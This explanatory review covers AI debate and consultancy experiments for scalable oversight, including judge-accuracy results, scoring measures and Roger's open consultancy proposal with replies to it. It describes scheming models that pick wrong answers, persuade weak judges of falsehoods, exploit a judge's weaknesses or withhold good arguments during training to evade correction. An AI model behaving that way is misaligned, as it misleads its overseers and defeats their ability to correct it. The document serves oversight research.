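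The team dropped the project, mainly because they could not get the models to argue competently for wrong answers on easy questions. They did not count the higher consultancy scores as evidence against debate. They had included consultancy partly to check whether the models could exploit judges who knew nothing about code. The models could not, so debate had nothing to protect the judges from. In principle, a skilled liar could have invented a false but consistent set of rules for the programming language, which a judge would have had to search the web to expose, and the judges hardly used the search tool.

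The postmortem suggests trying "helpful-only" models, which developers train to follow instructions but not to avoid lying, though the team did not have a good one. It also suggests training models specifically to be persuasive when they are wrong. Either approach would keep the assigned answers and replace the reluctant advocate.

### Assigned answers in 2026

Researchers still assign answers to more capable models. In October 2026, Carro and a larger team published the extended version of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes, and wrote ten pairs of specific statements about each, with one true and one false statement per pair. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with one version defending each statement, and the team presented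 the arguments in both orders, making 200 debates. As a consultant, the model defended the true and the false statement in separate runs, so the team balanced the sides without assigning them at random.

The researchers expected Opus to resist the false statements. They feared that, without further rules, two debaters trained to be truthful might drift towards the same position and differ only in wording. They therefore required each debater to stick to a broader claim about the topic, even if it contradicted the model's knowledge. In a debate about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, one debater had to argue throughout that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The debaters wrote their first-round arguments without seeing each other's. This debater wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," while its opponent pointed to Concorde.

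The rule keeps the debaters' positions distinct, but it may also weaken the dishonest debater. A skilled liar would probably admit that Concorde flew and lie only about American policy, which is much harder for a layperson to check, but the rule forbids this.

The study collected judgements from 507 people in five experiments and more than 75,000 decisions from AI models. Judges chose a statement before reading the arguments and again afterwards, so the researchers could see who had changed their mind. They balanced the human groups so that about half the people started with a false belief about the general topic. In the main results for single judges below, the AI models answered from their own knowledge.

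| Judge | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (92) | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People (80) | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | 0.041 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Among the people who read a debate, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and four switched the other way. In the consultancies, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. The consultancies did not make people more accurate, but they raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a bigger increase than after a debate.

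The human result supports debate, but less strongly than the title suggests. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. With 92 judges, a final accuracy of 57.6% is also statistically compatible with guessing. The result was better when the researchers combined the verdicts of three people who had read the same debate and gave more weight to confident ones. The accuracy of those groups rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

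The AI judges often had the facts already, so a debate could easily reduce their accuracy more than improve it. The order of the arguments seems to have affected Gemma-3-4B, a small model, more than their content did. It was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when that argument came second.

In another set of runs, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to adopt a true or false belief about the general topic before it judged. After a consultancy, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when it started with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it started with the false one. Because the consultant defended each side equally often, these shifts mostly cancelled out, and overall accuracy fell only from 51.5% to 48%. A balanced design can therefore leave average accuracy almost unchanged even when the consultant changes many verdicts.

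The researchers also note that fixed, assigned statements test average performance rather than the worst case. Their debaters had to defend whichever falsehood the team had written, while a real adversary could look for the one the judge was most likely to believe.

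## How the scores depend on having two known answers

All the usual scores in debate and consultancy experiments require two listed answers, so that a verdict for one counts against the other. Some also require an answer key.

### Scores based on the judge's probabilities

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer, so calculating the score requires an answer key. During the session, the judge's screen showed two possible scores, one for each answer that could be right.

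A debater's score was log₂ of the final probability that the judge gave to that debater's answer. The score had no deduction for length, because a deduction would have given a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly. Calculating the score doesn't require the answer key, but it does require two candidate answers. Their probabilities add up to 100%, so one debater's score can rise only if the other's falls. If the judge could move probability to "neither", both scores could fall in the same round.

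The researchers also needed the answer key to measure how much judges learned and how closely their confidence matched their accuracy. They calculated learning as log₂ of the final probability a judge gave the right answer divided by the starting probability, so a judge who moves from 50% to 90% gains 0.85 bits. Judges gained an average of 0.09 bits per round in human debates and at most 0.01 in the other three settings. Their confidence also matched their accuracy best in human debates, with an average gap of 11 percentage points, compared with 16 or 17 elsewhere.

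### Win rate

Khan and colleagues wanted to measure a debater's skill without the key, since people who supervise a more capable model may not have one. They used the win rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks a given debater's answer. Suppose debater *D*₁ defends the first answer to each of *N* questions, *D*₂ defends the second, and *J* is the judge. The win rate of *D*₁ is

*ω*₁(*D*₁, *D*₂, *J*) = (1/*N*) Σ 1{*J*(*q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ₁, *a*ᵢ₂) = *a*ᵢ₁}.

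The term in the sum is 1 if the judge picks the first answer to question *i* and 0 otherwise. Because some answers are easier to defend, the researchers swapped the debaters' answers, ran the debates again and averaged the two results. If *D*₁ wins 70% of the debates with the first set of answers and 40% with the second, the average is 55%. A debater with an average above 50% is more persuasive than its opponent.

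The averaged win rate also guards against concessions, which inflate judge accuracy. If the debater for the wrong answer concedes in 20% of debates and the judge is right in 70% of the others, accuracy is 76%, even though the judge has become no better at weighing arguments.

While writing their prompts, Khan and colleagues found that giving the debater with the wrong answer its own tips on deception raised accuracy, usually because the debater then admitted that it was defending the wrong answer. A small change to the consultant's prompt made the consultant concede on an extra 3% of questions. The team therefore chose prompts by win rate, which falls when a debater concedes.

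### Elo ratings

To rank many debaters at once, Khan and colleagues used Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each player has a single number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often each will win. If *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the ratings and *ω̄*₁ is the averaged win rate of *D*₁, then

*ω̄*₁ = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

Equal ratings predict a win rate of 50%, and a lead of 100 points predicts 64%. The researchers chose the ratings whose predicted win rates were closest to the observed ones.

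These overall ratings don't need the key, but the researchers also wanted to know whether defending the truth gives a debater an advantage. For that, they gave each debater two ratings, *E*ᶜ for when it defends right answers and *E*ᴵ for when it defends wrong ones. If *D*₁ has all the right answers, its win rate is

*ω*_C = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ᴵ − *E*₁ᶜ)/400)).

When both debaters are copies of the same model, the win rate of the debater arguing for the right answer equals the judge's accuracy. An accuracy of 75.6%, for example, corresponds to a lead of about 196 Elo points for the right answer.

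Kenton and colleagues used the same method, turning five debaters into ten players, but they divided the difference in ratings by 500 instead of 400, so the same win rate produces a 25% larger gap on their scale.

### Does persuasiveness help the judge?

Khan and colleagues created 20 debaters of varying skill from four language models. They mainly used best-of-*N* sampling, in which a model wrote *N* versions of an argument and GPT-4-Turbo picked the most persuasive one. Like the judge, GPT-4-Turbo had not seen the story. Some debaters also revised their arguments after comments from a critic model. Each debater met four opponents on 291 questions, arguing for each of the two answers in turn.

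The models had higher ratings when they defended right answers, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. The judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. This suggests that developers could get more truthful verdicts by training models to win debates, even if the developers didn't know any answers. But the researchers needed the answer key to find out that the judge's accuracy had risen.

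The effect may be weaker on other tasks. Kenton and colleagues found a modest increase in accuracy when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. When the judge and debaters saw the same material, stronger debaters made little difference.

Ratings from model judges also predict only roughly what persuades people. Khan and colleagues used human judges to compare two weaker debaters with their main one, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling, which had a rating of 141. Both weaker debaters led to lower accuracy, but their results were very similar even though one had a rating of 79 and the other −60.

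More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, partly for arithmetic reasons. Suppose a judge hears 100 consultants, half of them defending wrong answers, and agrees with 80. At best, the judge accepts all 50 right answers and 30 wrong ones and rejects the other 20, for an accuracy of 70%. If the judge agrees with all 100, accuracy falls to 50%. Debate has no such limit, because two copies of the same model always have an average win rate of 50%.

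The arithmetic sets only an upper limit, and the consultants' behaviour also affected the scores. Best-of-*N* sampling helped consultants more when they defended wrong answers. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for right answers, so they have more room to improve at deception. Recchia and colleagues discuss this result in connection with automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine.

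### Judge accuracy

For their main comparison, Khan and colleagues defined judge accuracy in a debate as accuracy when a model argues against a copy of itself, so that neither side has the more skilled debater. For a consultancy, they averaged over both assignments:

*α*(*D*, *J*) = ½ (*α*(*D*, −, *J*) + *α*(−, *D*, *J*)).

The dash marks the answer that nobody defends. The two terms are accuracy when the consultant defends the right answer and accuracy when the consultant defends the wrong one.

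In the human experiment, a random draw decided which answer each consultant defended, so some judges heard more honest consultants than others. A judge who heard 12 honest and 8 dishonest consultants and agreed with all of them would be right 60% of the time. Scoring the honest and dishonest consultants separately gives 100% and 0%, which average to 50%. The researchers could have given every judge equal numbers of each, but a judge who had agreed with several consultants in a row might then have started guessing that the next ones were wrong.

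The 21 judges were selected from 30 recruits based on how often each person agreed with the others and how well they explained their verdicts. This selection didn't use the answer key, but agreement is easy to measure only because everyone chooses from the same two answers. The judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The advocates in the main results were GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling.

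| Judge | No advocate | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

People were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, whether they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) or asked the questions themselves (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not make them more accurate in debates. The 60% accuracy for people without an advocate comes from a separate test with 24 questions, so the gains over it are approximate.

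The researchers also calculated how much each method narrowed the gap between an unaided judge and a judge with the full story. With the figures for model judges and the 92.5% ceiling, debate closed about 62% of the gap and consultancy about 13%.

Human judges reached 161 wrong verdicts. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater defending the right answer had chosen poor quotations. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

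The ten-point advantage of debate for human judges matches the gap that Michael and colleagues found with human advocates. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar gap for claims about COVID-19. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, up from 63.2%, and 60.0% of the time after a consultancy, down from 61.4%.

Accuracy on a single pair can't show whether a judge has learned about the topic or only which of two statements to pick. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes a test of this in which people judged one pair of statements after a debate about a different pair on the same general topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 1.0). Each judgement in this test required two pairs with known answers.

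### How often the consultant is right

Averaging over both assignments treats the consultant as right half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* includes this condition when it summarises the evidence that judges do better with debate. To see what happens at other rates, let *p* be the share of consultants who defend the right answer. Let *a* be the chance that the judge accepts right advice and *b* the chance that the judge rejects wrong advice. The judge can be right in two ways, so

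accuracy = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b*.

For a judge who always agrees, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so accuracy equals *p*.

The table compares this judge with two more realistic ones at *p* = 0.5 and at *p* = 0.88, the rate at which the model in one experiment by Kenton and colleagues chose the right answer. For illustration, it assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same when *p* changes. The first realistic judge has *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.6, close to the results of Michael and colleagues' human consultancies. The second uses the values from their GPT-4 consultancies.

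| Judge | *a* | *b* | Accuracy at *p* = 0.5 | Accuracy at *p* = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 1 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| Questions human consultants | 0.9 | 0.6 | 75% | 86.4% |
| Questions GPT-4 consultants | 0.74 | 0.87 | 80.5% | 75.6% |

At *p* = 0.5, careful questioning beats blind agreement by at least 25 points. At *p* = 0.88, blind agreement is the best of the three strategies. The judge in the second row catches 60% of the wrong advice but also rejects 10% of the right advice, and right advice is now much more common. To match blind agreement, this judge would have to catch about 73% of the wrong advice. The third judge becomes less accurate as the consultants improve, because this judge is better at rejecting wrong advice than at accepting right advice.

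In practice, *a* and *b* would probably change. A judge who knew that consultants were usually right would trust them more, which would raise *a* and lower *b*. Kenton and colleagues found that judges rejected wrong answers less often when the consultant had chosen them than when the experimenters had assigned them, probably because consultants choose wrong answers on harder questions.

### The agent score difference

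High accuracy at *p* = 0.88 may therefore reveal little about the judge. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, go further and argue that oversight methods should not be compared by judge accuracy. They imagine a method called OpenTrust, in which a model picks its own answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school-level maths problems, it was right more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would produce accurate verdicts on such problems without any oversight.

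They also object to the usual baselines. On a reading task, a judge without an advocate has less information than one who reads a debate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of debate. Assigned consultancy avoids that problem but is also a weak baseline, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. A judge who always hears both sides should do better than one who, half the time, hears only the wrong side. Arnesen, Rein and Michael addressed this with "double consultancy", in which the judge hears a separate consultant for each answer. Recchia and colleagues note that it was the strongest baseline in that study.

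Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much better an advocate does by telling the truth than by lying. They call this the agent score difference:

ASD = log *p*⊤ − log *p*⊥.

Here *p*⊤ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the advocate has argued for it. In a separate run, the advocate argues for the false answer, and *p*⊥ is the probability the judge gives to that answer. Because the two probabilities come from separate runs, they can add up to more than 1. If *p*⊤ is 0.8 and *p*⊥ is 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. If the two values were swapped, the difference would be −0.29, and the advocate would do better by lying.

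In a debate between identical models that write at the same time, one transcript covers both cases. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8, the false answer gets 0.2, and the agent score difference is log 4, or about 1.39. This difference therefore depends only on the probability the judge gives to the true answer.

The logarithm becomes infinite if the judge gives an answer zero probability, so the researchers reported results with a squared-error version instead:

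ASD = −|(*p*⊤, *p*⊥) − (1, 0)|² + |(*p*⊤, *p*⊥) − (0, 1)|².

This simplifies to 2(*p*⊤ − *p*⊥), which ranges from −2 to 2. The consultancy example above would score 0.4 and the debate example 1.2.

### What the new measure showed

Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 problems from GSM8K. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and the advocates were three stronger models, two of which also ran with a calculator. Besides debate and consultancy, the researchers tried a method they called Propaganda, in which the judge reads one argument for one answer and can't ask questions. They see it as a simplified form of RLHF.

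| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| Propaganda | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate scored highest, but only slightly above the judge alone, and consultancy scored far below both. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, however, judges did better with a consultant than alone. The tasks probably explain much of this difference. A judge answering questions about a story it can't see has little to lose by listening to a consultant, but GPT-4o-mini could already solve many of the maths problems, and a consultant could talk it out of a correct answer.

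The researchers attribute the gap between Propaganda and consultancy to the conversation, because questioning the consultant seemed to make the judge easier to manipulate. But the prompts also differed. Consultants were told that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct and that their only goal was to convince the judge, while the Propaganda prompt had no such line. Khan and colleagues also found the opposite on reading questions, where extra rounds of questioning made consultants with wrong answers less persuasive.

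Sudhir and colleagues also estimated how an advocate might respond to these incentives. In their model, the probability that it argues for the truth is

e^(ASD/*β*) / (1 + e^(ASD/*β*)),

where a larger *β* means a more random choice. With *β* = 1, the value they used, the best consultancy score gives a probability of about 59% and the best debate score about 81%. In the earlier formula for consultancy, the experimenter supplies *p*. Here it depends on how well the method rewards honesty.

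The squared-error version is closer to judge accuracy than the criticism suggests. If the judge accepts or rejects each answer outright, *p*⊤ is *a* and *p*⊥ is 1 − *b*, so the score is 2(*a* + *b* − 1). Accuracy in an assigned consultancy is ½(*a* + *b*), so the two always rank methods in the same order. The logarithmic version can rank them differently because it depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, not their difference. The new measure still has an advantage over accuracy in consultancies where the model picks its side, because a model that is usually right can't raise its score just by being trusted.

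The agent score difference also depends on the answer pair as much as accuracy does. Sudhir and colleagues state that their method needs a correct and an incorrect answer for every question. GSM8K supplies only the correct one, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet draft at least three plausible wrong solutions per problem, evaluate them and refine the best. An obvious mistake in the wrong solution lowers *p*⊥ and makes any method appear to reward honesty. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a setup in which the judge evaluates one proposed answer, but the agent score difference always requires a second run with a false answer.

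Sudhir and colleagues suggest that their framework could extend beyond true and false answers by giving each possible answer a value, such as a quality rating. The experimenter would then need to know those values in advance.

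## The case for letting the consultant choose its answer

In an assigned consultancy, the experimenter decides how often the consultant is right. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) argued that researchers should let the consultant choose its own answer, even if it may be scheming, that is, pretending to cooperate while pursuing other goals. A scheming model could choose the wrong answer, but Roger argued that training can penalize that choice, provided true answers are easier to defend than false ones.

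### How open consultancy works

The proposal, published in March 2024, is a way of training a consultant. Each round has four steps:

1. The consultant reads a question with two possible answers and picks one.
2. It writes a justification for that answer.
3. The judge reads both and states how likely the answer is to be right.
4. The consultant receives that probability as its reward.

Roger describes assigned consultancy as a training method too, with a random draw replacing the consultant's choice in step 1. Neither version needs an answer key to train the consultant, because the judge provides the reward.

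Assigned and open consultancy differ more after training. To answer a new question with assigned consultancy, the user picks a side at random, asks the consultant to justify it and follows the judge's verdict. With open consultancy, the user asks the consultant to pick a side as if it would have to justify its choice, and takes that side as the answer without using a judge. Similarly, in the 2018 debate proposal, the user reads the trained agent's opening answer and skips the argument.

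Open consultancy lets the consultant choose which answer to argue for instead of assigning it one, but Roger defines the method only for binary questions, so the consultant must still choose from a fixed pair. In the case of Captain Orrin, it could choose the disease or the fuel shortage, but it could not answer that the ship's owners had ordered her home.

Later researchers use the name more loosely, as Recchia and colleagues point out. Kenton and colleagues let a model choose and defend an answer without training it to be convincing, as did Recchia and colleagues. Roger considers the training essential. Without it, a model that picks the right answer may have been honest to begin with, and researchers learn little about a scheming one.

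Ordinary RLHF is already close to open consultancy, since the model chooses what to answer. The two main differences, Roger notes, are that the reward model usually rewards other things besides convincingness, and that it may have learned some of the true answers from its training data.

### The convincingness argument

If the best case for the right answer is more convincing than the best case for the wrong one, a consultant that maximizes its reward will defend the right answer.

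Suppose Orrin's judge gives the disease a probability of 80% after hearing the best case for it, and the fuel shortage 60% after hearing the best case for that. The consultant gets a reward of 0.8 for defending the disease and 0.6 for the fuel shortage, so training pushes it towards the disease, whichever answer it would otherwise defend.

Assigned consultancy can fail on the same question. A judge who accepts any answer above 50% would accept both, so the verdict would depend on which answer the consultant was randomly assigned and be right half the time. A judge who knew to require 70% would always be right, but the judge can't learn from a single session where to set the threshold. In open consultancy, the judge doesn't need a threshold because the consultant compares the two cases.

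If *W* is greater than *R*, the consultant learns to pick the wrong answer. If the two are equal, the reward favours neither answer, so a scheming model can choose the wrong one without losing reward, while assigned consultancy would still be right half the time. Roger replies that anyone who knew a question was like this should flip a coin instead of consulting an AI. That works for ties, which a supervisor can detect by having the consultant argue both sides and comparing the judge's probabilities, but not when the wrong answer has the better case, because the supervisor would have to know which answer was wrong to recognise such a question.

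A simple calculation shows what this means over many questions. Let *r* be the share of questions on which the right answer has the better case, and let *q* be the share on which the judge's bar falls between the two cases. If *q* is the same whichever answer has the better case, and the consultant predicts the judge perfectly, then

- accuracy in open consultancy is *r*;
- accuracy in assigned consultancy is ½ + *q*(*r* − ½).

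If *r* is 70% and *q* is 50%, open consultancy is right 70% of the time and assigned consultancy 60%. If *r* is 40% and *q* is still 50%, open consultancy is right 40% of the time and assigned consultancy 45%. Letting the consultant choose amplifies the judge's existing tendency, so it helps only if the correct answer has the better case on more than half of the questions.

The argument also assumes that training has time to work and that the model cooperates with it. Roger lists three ways it could fail, all of which also apply to debate. A scheming model might accept a low reward on a few questions if a few wrong answers were enough to cause a catastrophe. It might avoid trying good arguments during training, so that training never reinforces them. Or it might be so persuasive that it could defend true and false answers equally well.

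### A noisy judge

Roger goes further and argues that open consultancy can sometimes beat debate. One toy model gives each answer a convincingness score drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. The mean is +*e* for the right answer and −*e* for the wrong one. In a debate, the answer with the higher score wins.

The difference between the two scores has a mean of 2*e* and a standard deviation of √2·*s*. Debate is therefore right with probability

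Φ(2*e* / (√2·*s*)) = Φ(√2·*e*/*s*),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. If *e* is a tenth of *s*, this is about 56%, barely better than a coin flip. An open consultant that cannot foresee the noise knows only that the right answer scores higher on average, so it always picks the right answer.

The table adds assigned consultancy, assuming that the judge accepts any case with a score above zero, which makes its accuracy Φ(*e*/*s*).

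| *e*/*s* | Assigned consultancy | Debate | Open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 76% | 100% |
| 1 | 84% | 92% | 100% |

Open consultancy does better than debate here because the judge's noise averages out over the thousands of verdicts a consultant receives in training. A single debate gets only one noisy verdict per question. Even with *e* at a tenth of *s*, about 200 scored arguments for each side would make the difference in average reward twice its standard error. After training, the judge's noise can no longer affect the answer.

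The result depends on five assumptions:

- The right answer has the higher average score on every question.
- The consultant knows which answer is right.
- The noise in one score is independent of the noise in the other.
- The consultant cannot predict the noise.
- Hearing both cases together does not change the score of either.

Roger states the last three and calls them somewhat unrealistic. If the noise were partly shared, for example because a tired judge gave both cases low scores, the shared part would cancel out in a debate, and debate would do better.

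The result is especially sensitive to the assumption about prediction when *e* is small. If the consultant can foresee a share *f* of the noise variance, it picks the side it expects to score higher this time, and its accuracy falls to Φ(√2·*e* / (*s*√*f*)). In this model, a consultant that predicts its judge better therefore gives the correct answer less often. With *e* at a tenth of *s*, foreseeing only 1% of the variance lowers accuracy from 100% to 92%. Foreseeing a quarter lowers it to 61%, and a consultant that foresees all of it does no better than debate.

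In another of Roger's toy models, the judge can read only Spanish, but the consultant does not know this and quotes from texts in many languages. A Spanish quotation for the right answer makes the judge certain, and any other quotation leaves the judge at 50%. If 2% of the texts are in Spanish, debate is right on those and on half of the rest, for an accuracy of 51%. An open consultant always defends the right answer in case the judge understands the quotation, but its expected reward for doing so is only about one percentage point higher than for defending the wrong answer. If the consultant learned which language the judge reads, it could lie about the other 98% of texts without losing any reward.

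### Calculations with an unknown result

Letting the consultant choose its answer also affects how it can reason. Suppose the question is whether a mathematical statement is true, and the only way to find out is a long calculation whose result nobody can guess. An advocate assigned to "true" who does the calculation honestly in front of the judge has an even chance of proving its own answer wrong and being penalised for it. It does better to skip the calculation and write a justification for the answer it was given.

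Roger therefore suggests a variant in which the consultant reasons in writing before it commits to an answer. The consultant's best strategy is then to do the calculation and defend the result. The judge could encourage this, because starting a calculation without knowing where it will lead is a sign of good faith.

The advantage is largest when the advocate has no private notes. With private notes, an advocate assigned an answer can do the calculation out of the judge's sight and learn the true answer. But the half of advocates assigned a false answer still have to hide this work and construct a different argument.

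### Michael's reply: compare it with open debate

Julian Michael, first author of the study that introduced the consultancy baseline, agreed in a comment under *Open consultancy* that the idea was useful but argued that it was not specific to consultancy. In debate training as Michael imagines it, the reward for winning also teaches the model to choose the answer most likely to convince the judge. The model then debates that answer against the next most likely winner. The judge could also see the model's estimate of each answer's chance of winning. On a binary question, this amounts to open debate, and Michael considers it the fair comparison for open consultancy.

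Michael also thought a debater could reason before choosing its answer, by sampling many chains of reasoning and counting how often each answer came out. Roger agreed that this is often a good way to produce the case for the right answer, but thought it might be a terrible way to produce one for the wrong answer. A debater that keeps sampling until a calculation happens to support a false answer is looking for a mistake. It would usually need to add an argument written to fit that answer.

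Michael explained that the researchers split right and wrong answers evenly to measure how much information each method gives the judge, not as a way to answer real questions. That gain is easiest to see when the judge starts with no information. A judge at even odds has one bit to gain, while one who already knows that the consultant is right 90% of the time has only about 0.47 bits to gain. Differences between methods therefore shrink and become harder to detect. Researchers would also need to correct for different starting accuracies, and human judges might find it harder to keep their confidence in line with their accuracy.

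The researchers also had a practical reason. In March 2024, they had not yet got debate training to work, so they had no trained debater whose predicted chances of winning could serve as starting probabilities. They gave debate even odds and had to give consultancy the same.

Michael expected the open versions to become more important once models chose their answers during training. Consultancy might then perform as well as debate, or the two methods might fail on different questions. Experiments with fixed pairs at even odds would not reveal either outcome. Judges might also become inattentive if the model were nearly always right. Concentrating supervision on cases where the model is likely to be wrong could remedy this by bringing the odds of a correct answer back towards 50/50.

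Roger accepted most of this and distinguished two purposes for a baseline. Researchers trying to make debate work can use assigned consultancy to test whether the second debater contributes anything. Those who want the best way to use an untrusted expert should compare debate with the strongest alternative, which is more likely to be open consultancy. Both uses seem sound, but only the second supports Roger's advice to replace the old baseline.

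Michael's point about training also weakens the claim that open consultancy beats debate. The noisy-judge model compares a consultant that has learned from thousands of verdicts with a debate decided by a single verdict. Roger's own post describes a version of debate without this disadvantage, called distilled debate. A model learns to predict who would win the debate, and the user takes the predicted winner as the answer. This averages out the judge's noise, as open consultancy does, and keeps the benefit of an opponent who points out mistakes. However, the user no longer sees a debate behind the final decision, and the model cannot reason its way to an answer before taking a side.

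*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* has since used open consultancy as its main baseline. In a comment on a related post, *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), Michael granted that open consultancy seems more realistic in some ways but maintained that scalable oversight research still has to test the adversarial setting.

### Khan's reply: truth may need an opponent

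Akbir Khan, who led the Khan et al. experiments, made the more fundamental objection that Roger treats convincingness as a property of the argument, when it also depends on the judge and the protocol. An argument that persuades a judge when unopposed may fail once an opponent has replied.

Khan's example is the square root of 3, which is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. A consultant could make a plausible case that it is rational or that it is irrational, and a judge who knew little mathematics might accept either. To fill in the example, a dishonest consultant could say that the square root of 3 is 1.732, or 433/250, and therefore rational. On its own this looks like a proof, but an opponent could refute it with one multiplication, because 433/250 squared is 2.999824, not 3.

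Both answers can get a high probability in separate consultancies, but not in a single debate. Khan therefore saw no reason to assume that the right answer would have the more convincing case in a consultancy, even if it does in a debate. Where the wrong answer has the better case, a scheming consultant would choose it every time, and assigned consultancy would be the better method. (The comment states this inequality the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

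Khan also rejected the assumption that each case stays the same when the two are heard together, since debate is meant to let the advocates attack each other's arguments. Khan thought this mattered most when the judge lacks expertise. In AI control, which studies how to use models safely even if they are scheming, the difficulty may instead be that people have time to check only a few outputs. Khan considered open consultancy the better baseline there.

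Roger conceded that debate would probably work better with very capable models, largely because the interaction between arguments is often important. Roger thought experiments should determine how soon this starts to matter and on which tasks. Roger also acknowledged that the post might have overstated the advantage over assigned consultancy, but still thought that supervisors should be able to recognise questions on which the judge has no useful signal.

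Existing experiments suggest that truth has some advantage even without an opponent. Roger pointed to the results of Khan and colleagues, whose model judge accepted consultants more often when they defended the right answer, even after best-of-*N* sampling had made them more persuasive. The gap in percentage points narrowed as *N* grew, but Roger expected it to widen when measured in odds. For example, if acceptance rates rose from 80% and 60% to 95% and 85%, the gap would halve from 20 points to 10, but the odds of acceptance for the right answer would rise from 2.7 to 3.4 times those for the wrong one.

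The agent score difference of Sudhir and colleagues tests the same condition. In their consultancy experiments on school maths problems, the judge gave the right answer a probability 14 to 19 points higher than the wrong one when the consultant defended each in turn. This advantage is real but far smaller than the one in debate. It is also an average, so there could be many problems on which the wrong answer had the better case, and a consultant that could choose its side would have a reason to find them.

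Training might increase that danger. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reinforcement-style training raised a consultant's rate of convincing the judge from 36% to 52%. The consultant became more repetitive and learned tactics that worked on its own judge but not on other models. Those tactics exploit one judge's weaknesses and don't require the answer to be true. But the experimenters assigned the answers, so the study doesn't show which side such a consultant would have chosen.

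Roger estimated a 70% chance that open consultancy would beat both debate and assigned consultancy on QuALITY if researchers trained the consultant with reinforcement learning. Roger's estimate for GPQA was 50%, for the variant in which the consultant reasons before it answers.

### Training the judge

Even a successful open consultancy would need assigned answers if the judge were also being trained. If the open consultant were nearly always right, the judge might learn from its record to accept everything it wrote. The consultant would then earn the maximum reward for any answer, so training could no longer correct the consultant.

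Roger's solution is for the judge to score each justification as if the side had been assigned at random rather than chosen by the consultant. Teaching the judge to do this would still require assigned consultancy on similar questions with known answers. Researchers would train a consultant to defend randomly assigned sides while training the judge to guess whether each side was right.

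## What happened when models chose between the listed answers

Kenton and colleagues tested versions of open consultancy and open debate in the same year Roger proposed open consultancy. In their open debate, the protagonist defends the model's own answer, and the other debater defends the opposing one. The experiment shows how weak judges respond when a strong model defends the answer it would have given anyway.

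### The results with assigned sides

The study used nine tasks with 128 two-option questions each and took about five million model calls.

| Type of task | Tasks | What the judge can see |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | QuALITY, BoolQ, GPQA with an article | The question, but not the article |
| Closed | MMLU, GSM8K, PrOntoQA, TruthfulQA, GPQA | Everything the advocates see |
| Multimodal | MMMU, college-level questions with images | Everything the advocates see |

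Gemini 1.5 Pro played the consultant and both debaters. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only judge that could read images. Sessions lasted three rounds, and each advocate had 150 words per turn.

When the researchers assigned the sides, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. On extractive tasks, every judge except Gemma 7B also did better with a debate than alone, although all of them did best when they could read the article. On closed tasks, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037) and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1), while Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better alone. Kenton and colleagues suspect that Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit much from a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so they consider the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the best guide to oversight of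 a stronger model.

Changes to the procedure mattered little. One round worked as well as three, and letting debaters pick the most persuasive of four drafts did not make judges noticeably more accurate. Asking judges to reason step by step before their verdict either made no difference or made them less accurate, perhaps because weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored the advocates' better arguments.

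### How the models "chose"

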